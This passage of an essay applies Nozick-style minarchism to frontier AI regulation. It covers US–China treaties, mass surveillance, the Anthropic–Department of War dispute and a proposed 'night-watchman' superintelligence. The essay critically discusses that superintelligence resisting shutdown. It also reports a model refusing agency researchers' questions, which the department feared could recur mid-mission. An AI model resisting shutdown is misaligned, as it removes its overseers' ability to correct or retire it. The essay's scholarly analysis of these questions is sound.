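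Competition is also the main argument against restricting developers at home. President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent has made a defensive version of the argument, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks. According to this argument, the state has to protect its residents from hostile governments, and a restriction slows only the developers who obey it, so a law meant to make people safer could leave them facing a stronger enemy.

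This is a good reason not to restrict systems that endanger nobody at home, but a much weaker reason not to restrict systems that do. Letting a firm risk its neighbors' lives to make the country stronger sacrifices some people for the rest, which side constraints forbid. The state also prevents the neighbors from closing the laboratory themselves, so it owes them protection in return. And a lead may be worth less than it seems, because a rival could steal a leading model's weights if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that American firms can't keep out the best foreign spies.

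The risk of losing control of an AI system hardly depends on who builds it. Suppose an American project and a Chinese one each have an independent 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9 percent, and if only the American one stops, it is 3 percent. Stopping would remove about half the danger, but Americans would still face the other half and might also face a stronger China.

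Racing probably raises the risk of each project as well. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared it might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable limit at a three-in-a-million chance, and the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent because they think losing would be worse. Even the skeptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12 percent, for all AI development until 2100, is 400 times Compton's limit.

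### May a treaty bind people who never signed it?

If both countries agreed to stop, neither would fall behind, which would answer the race argument. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium could work. Armies want the abilities that would trigger the pause, such as hacking, and without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They call such a treaty "toothless," but some of their own proposals could make it enforceable. Satellites can spot undeclared data centers, and an AI inspector might one day examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether it complied, without revealing any secrets. The threat of sabotage would also give governments a reason to admit inspectors.

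A libertarian's first objection is that a treaty is a contract between governments, and a contract binds only those who sign it, which AI developers would not have done. Nozick's state has only the rights that individuals gave it, so it can't acquire a new power over its citizens by making a promise to China. American constitutional law is less strict. In 1920, in a case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass laws to carry out a treaty even if it might not have had the power to pass them otherwise. A minarchist should find that alarming, since two governments could then enlarge their powers by agreement.

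He can still support a treaty that only coordinates powers the state already has. If running a certain kind of system wrongs the people it endangers, the state may forbid it with or without a treaty. Under a treaty, other states promise to do the same. A treaty also helps in Nozick's harder case, where each project is safe enough to allow but all of them together are too dangerous. If the treaty stops everyone, no developer can gain from the others' restraint.

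Inspections need not override rights either. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors to visit private chemical plants, and under the American law that carries it out, officials generally need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. The same rule could work for data centers. An AI treaty would not give anyone a right to use force against countries that never signed it. To use force, the signers would have to show that a project there was dangerous enough to justify self-defense, as they would without a treaty.

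### Where the United States and China stand

No such treaty is close. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council as calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

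Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the chip rule took effect. Afterward, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control and that two Chinese ministries objected to the chip rule.

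A strict minarchist could accept all the agreements so far, since a hotline coerces nobody and a pledge about military decisions binds only governments and their own armies. But because the agreements don't bind private parties, they do nothing about a private laboratory that loses control of its system, though one government might warn the other sooner. Even agreements between the American and Chinese armies are slow. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in early December that the two armies were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

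Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, at that summit. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree on a "pact" of common AI standards when the leaders meet in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report summarized in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One person familiar with the talks described the approach as something like a coalition of the willing. A voluntary pact would appeal to libertarians, but Burnham would need the approval of the United States and China, because a pact without them would leave out most of the important laboratories.

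## Would a state with these powers still be minimal?

To enforce a training limit, a treaty or an emergency shutdown, officials have to find the people who break it. Nozick defines the minimal state by its functions, and a state with only one function could still search every house to carry it out. His side constraints limit the means a state may use, because they forbid it to use force on people who endanger nobody, however good its purpose. A state can therefore have strong powers and still be minimal if it uses them only against people who violate rights or impose too much risk on others. Searching every home to find a few dangerous people would not meet that condition.

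Side constraints give much less protection against observation. A camera on a public street crosses nobody's boundary, and neither does buying records from a willing seller. American law draws a similar line, as Mounk and Ball discuss in a conversation published by the magazine Persuasion. The government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it may buy commercial data about him and analyze it. Until recently, most people escaped this scrutiny because analysts were too expensive to assign to them. Patel estimates in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI could examine a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year. If the price fell tenfold annually, as he expects, the same coverage would cost about $30 million a year after three years. A minarchist could object to the taxes, or to companies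 that sell data they promised to keep private, but to object to the watching itself he needs a right to privacy that is more than a property right.

### How far would enforcement reach?

At present, a state that wanted to limit the largest training runs would have to watch only the few companies with enough chips. The blog post *AI doomers will doom us* predicts that enforcement would spread, and that officials would have to monitor every chip factory, then look for secret ones, then check who was using unusual amounts of electricity. The prediction exaggerates the problem for now, since nobody builds advanced chip factories in secret.

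The prediction becomes more plausible as training gets cheaper. If the cost kept falling tenfold a year, a rule that at first covered a few laboratories would eventually cover almost every home with a computer. The state's purpose would be the same, but it would no longer be minimal, because it would have to search people it had no reason to suspect.

### Huemer's case for watching everyone

Huemer fears that technology may one day let a single person destroy the human species. If it does, he suggests, everyone might need close monitoring at all times, especially government officials, so that others could step in as soon as somebody tried. Huemer doesn't welcome this conclusion. He lists "a better alternative" but leaves it blank and asks his readers to fill it in. According to the forum discussion *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, he told Patel in 2021 that this kind of danger was "the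 strongest argument for a strong state," and he still had no answer that satisfied him.

Part of his case rests on future people. If 8 billion people at a time live for 80 years each, and the species lasts another million years, there will be 100 trillion more lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is then an expected loss of 100 million lives. Followers of Nozick can't use this calculation, because people who never come to exist have no rights that anyone could violate. But they don't need it, since whoever destroyed the species would also kill 8 billion living people.

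Many libertarians reply that the state is the bigger danger. In *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, the writer Max Borders points out that governments have committed all the largest mass killings and complains that nobody regulates the regulators. A review from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that governments alone are responsible for the threat of nuclear war. Huemer grants that governments create existential risks, but he is nearly certain that humanity would be gone within a year if every individual could destroy it. He thinks it would last far longer if only the largest governments could, because almost everyone wants to live and a large group is therefore very unlikely to choose extinction.

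That is a good answer about extinction, but it doesn't address permanent tyranny. A state that could stop anyone trying to destroy humanity could also stop all of its opponents. Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admits that this involves guesswork, but he warns that people who turn to world government for protection against catastrophes could help bring about a totalitarian one. One of Huemer's readers argued in Huemer's own terms that if tyranny halved the quality of 100 trillion future lives, the loss would be as great as losing 50 trillion of them.

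Another reply is that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent catastrophe. In the discussion below *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against Bostrom's version of the argument, the essay's author argued that cheap vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered disease without surveillance, and that a state that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping anything. Critics responded that Bostrom has in mind a technology that defenses can't stop, and that very strong surveillance might be needed only for a while.

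Huemer's own premises strengthen the doubt that surveillance would be enough. Like other defenses, surveillance would have to succeed every time. If 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people each tried to destroy it, the watchers could miss only one attempt in 100,000 to keep the chance of disaster to 1 percent, and no police force has ever been that reliable. Surveillance therefore helps most when few people have the means to destroy the world, which is also when targeted restrictions work best.

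Another suggestion was to monitor dangerous technology instead of people, with built-in software that would report misuse or shut the device down. Huemer answered that people would disable the software. He is probably right about a genetic-engineering kit in somebody's garage, but his answer is less convincing for a data center with thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, where inspectors could check the machines without reading anybody's private messages. As long as dangerous AI needs that much equipment, the state can avoid monitoring most people.

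Huemer has also mentioned "distributed monitoring," an idea he found in the novelist Neal Stephenson's work, though he wasn't ready to advocate it. It presumably means that many people would watch one another instead of a single agency watching them all. That would avoid what one forum commenter called the "single-point-of-failure" in Huemer's plan. For AI, the nearest practical equivalent may be protecting laboratory employees who report dangers, because they can see what is running on the laboratory's servers and neighbors can't.

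### Ball's advice to people who distrust the state

In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball predicts that once the security agencies understand what frontier AI can do, they will "go nuts" and try to keep it for themselves and whomever they trust. He calls this "the ultimate dystopia to avoid," because the state would gain an unprecedented instrument of tyranny and everyone else would lose AI's benefits. He says that libertarians who share this fear have mostly denied or played down the catastrophic risks, which will at best delay the agencies a little. He thinks libertarians should take up the issue themselves and define the state's role narrowly before the agencies define it.

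His own proposal is to create private institutions between the state and the laboratories. These institutions would shield the firms' business from officials while giving the state some assurance about safety. He draws on Cowen, who wants methods of "perpetual interference" that make AI somewhat safer and give governments the feeling of control, "but not too much control."

Whether a minarchist can accept these institutions depends on whether firms join voluntarily. If they do, the institutions are ordinary certifiers, and even an anarcho-capitalist would not object. If the law forces firms to join, the institutions exercise the state's power, and Nozick's state can't delegate a power it doesn't have. Ball's warning that the state will step in anyway is good political advice, but it doesn't show that the state would be entitled to do so.

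### What happened to Anthropic

Ball cites the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an example of what he fears. The Department signed a contract in June 2024 to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for classified work, and expanded the contract in July 2025. Both versions restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A new official then decided such terms were too onerous and tried to renegotiate them. In March 2026, when Anthropic refused to give way on those two points, the secretary of war declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

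The department reasonably worried that a supplier could switch off technology the army depends on. Patel defends Anthropic, but says that in the secretary's place he would probably have refused the deal for that reason. A minimal state needs a working army and may buy from whomever it likes. But the department also tried to stop its contractors from using Claude. According to Patel, it also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Forcing a company to provide a service on terms it rejects is coercion against someone who has attacked nobody, which side constraints forbid.

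Two courts then reached opposite results on the same facts. In August, a judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference to the laws involved. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might. The appeals court also found that the designation had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy.

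Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that satisfied the appeals court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. The court asked only whether the secretary's judgment was reasonable, and held that ambiguities in the law should be resolved in the government's favor because national security was involved. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, as the California court had held for the other law.

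Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably will, because it has reversed such rulings in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank has cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI in support of the department. Such warnings may be good evidence that a developer's systems are dangerous, but they are not much evidence about whether the developer is an unreliable supplier.

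The dispute supports Ball's prediction that the security agencies will want control over frontier AI. It is weaker evidence about how officials would use a power to prevent catastrophes, because the department was trying to remove limits on a model, not to make it safer.

### Is classical liberalism in crisis?

Compact argues that Ball's position exposes a crisis in classical liberalism. Classical liberals want the state to leave business alone because they think this makes everyone richer and prevents tyranny. But leaders of the AI industry say their technology may create a "permanent underclass." Many of them have also adopted Bostrom's idea of a "singleton," a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and believe they are building the means to create one. Leaving the industry alone could then produce the world government that classical liberals fear. Compact notes that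 Ball is intrigued by the idea that AI might one day perform the core functions of the state.

Ball replied that he doesn't consider a singleton likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted. Much of that change was "done to people rather than by them," he said, but it turned out for the better. He added that a reasonable person at the time might still have opposed it.

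Compact's criticism applies to libertarians who fear only governments, but Nozick's constraints also bind companies. A firm that gained a monopoly on force would be in the position of his dominant protective association, and it would have no more right than a government to rule people who had done nothing wrong. A minimal state would have to be strong enough to stop such a firm, so it can't treat every power over developers as a step toward tyranny.

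### A superintelligent night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes giving the protective function to a machine. It borrows Nozick's term for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would keep the peace between countries. The United States and China would build the ASI together as part of a treaty. It would stop invasions and large acts of bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn Russia that the attack was bound to fail and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. The ASI would watch the world as unobtrusively as it could. It would also prevent or inspect rival superintelligences, much as Nozick's dominant association stops others from using dangerous methods.

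This could be the alternative that Huemer asked for, since a machine might watch everyone without any official reading the results. But its duties go beyond a night watchman's. It would stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early and prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics." One of the writer's examples is an American threat to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. Such a threat is nasty, but drawing a picture isn't force, theft or fraud. The writer also accepts that China might join only if the machine ignored an invasion of Taiwan, the kind of attack a protective state exists to prevent.

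An important objection is that "initiating violence" is too vague an instruction to delegate. People disagree about whether trespassing or squatting counts as violence. Between countries, the machine would have to decide whether Chinese police arresting people in Taiwan counted as an invasion, and whether outsiders could defend a region that tried to secede to escape a genocide. Courts also have to interpret equally vague words, but they do so case by case, and people can appeal or elect lawmakers to change the law. Under the proposal, a panel of people could interpret the rules instead, or the machine could simulate a panel and follow what its members agreed on, but a simulated panel would leave the machine interpreting the limits on its own power.

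The major powers could change the machine's duties or retire it only by consensus, and it would resist any other attempt to shut it down. A single country that benefited from it could therefore keep it running against the wishes of all the others. The proposal also assumes that developers already know how to control a superintelligence, so it offers no protection against losing control of one.

### Four limits a minarchist could demand

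If a human state holds these powers, a minarchist could ask for narrow scope, judicial proof, expiry dates and compensation. Narrow scope seems the most valuable of these, because the outcome of the Anthropic cases depended largely on whether a law covered an "adversary" or "any person." Patel warns that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" would hand a would-be despot "a fully loaded bazooka." A government could call a model deceptive for criticizing its tariffs, or a security threat for refusing to help with surveillance. The law could instead name the danger, for example a system that can kill large numbers of people and that its developer can't reliably stop. That definition would cover loss of control but not a chatbot's opinions. But any definition narrow enough to prevent abuse might miss a danger that nobody has imagined, and lawmakers would then have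 to pass a new law in time.

Judicial proof means the state must convince a court before it restricts anyone. A court's approval isn't enough by itself. For years, a secret court let officials collect Americans' phone records in bulk under a 2001 law that allowed them to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court excused the department's failure to follow a procedure the law required as a harmless mistake. A minarchist should therefore insist that the state carry the burden of proof and that the developer be able to answer the evidence. This limit suits large laboratories, which keep records and can't easily hide. If a system is already escaping, officials may have to shut it down first and justify the order to a judge within days.

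The same limit rules out monitoring everyone. Suppose surveillance of 8 billion people flagged 99 percent of 1,000 plotters and one in every 1,000 innocent people. It would produce 990 true alarms and about 8 million false ones, so only about one alarm in 8,000 would identify a plotter. Such an alarm could not be probable cause for a search.

An expiry date makes a power lapse unless lawmakers renew it. Officials seldom give up a power, so the burden should fall on those who want to keep it. The law behind the phone program had such a date, and Congress extended it several times. Lawmakers did not use the deadline to end bulk collection until 2015, two years after Snowden revealed the program. Expiry dates work much better when the public knows what lawmakers are renewing. They suit an early limit on training, which mainly gives people time to build defenses. But the danger may grow as training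 gets cheaper, so the power could lapse just when people need it most. A minarchist would want the superintelligent night watchman to shut down on a fixed date unless every major power agreed to keep it.

Compensation would make officials more careful about acting on weak evidence, because a firm that the state closed by mistake would have a strong claim under Nozick's principle, while a firm whose work really is too dangerous can claim little for its lost profits. This shouldn't delay an urgent shutdown, because the state can pay afterward. But compensation does almost nothing to restrain a state that watches everyone, because the people it protects, who would owe the money, are the same people it watches.
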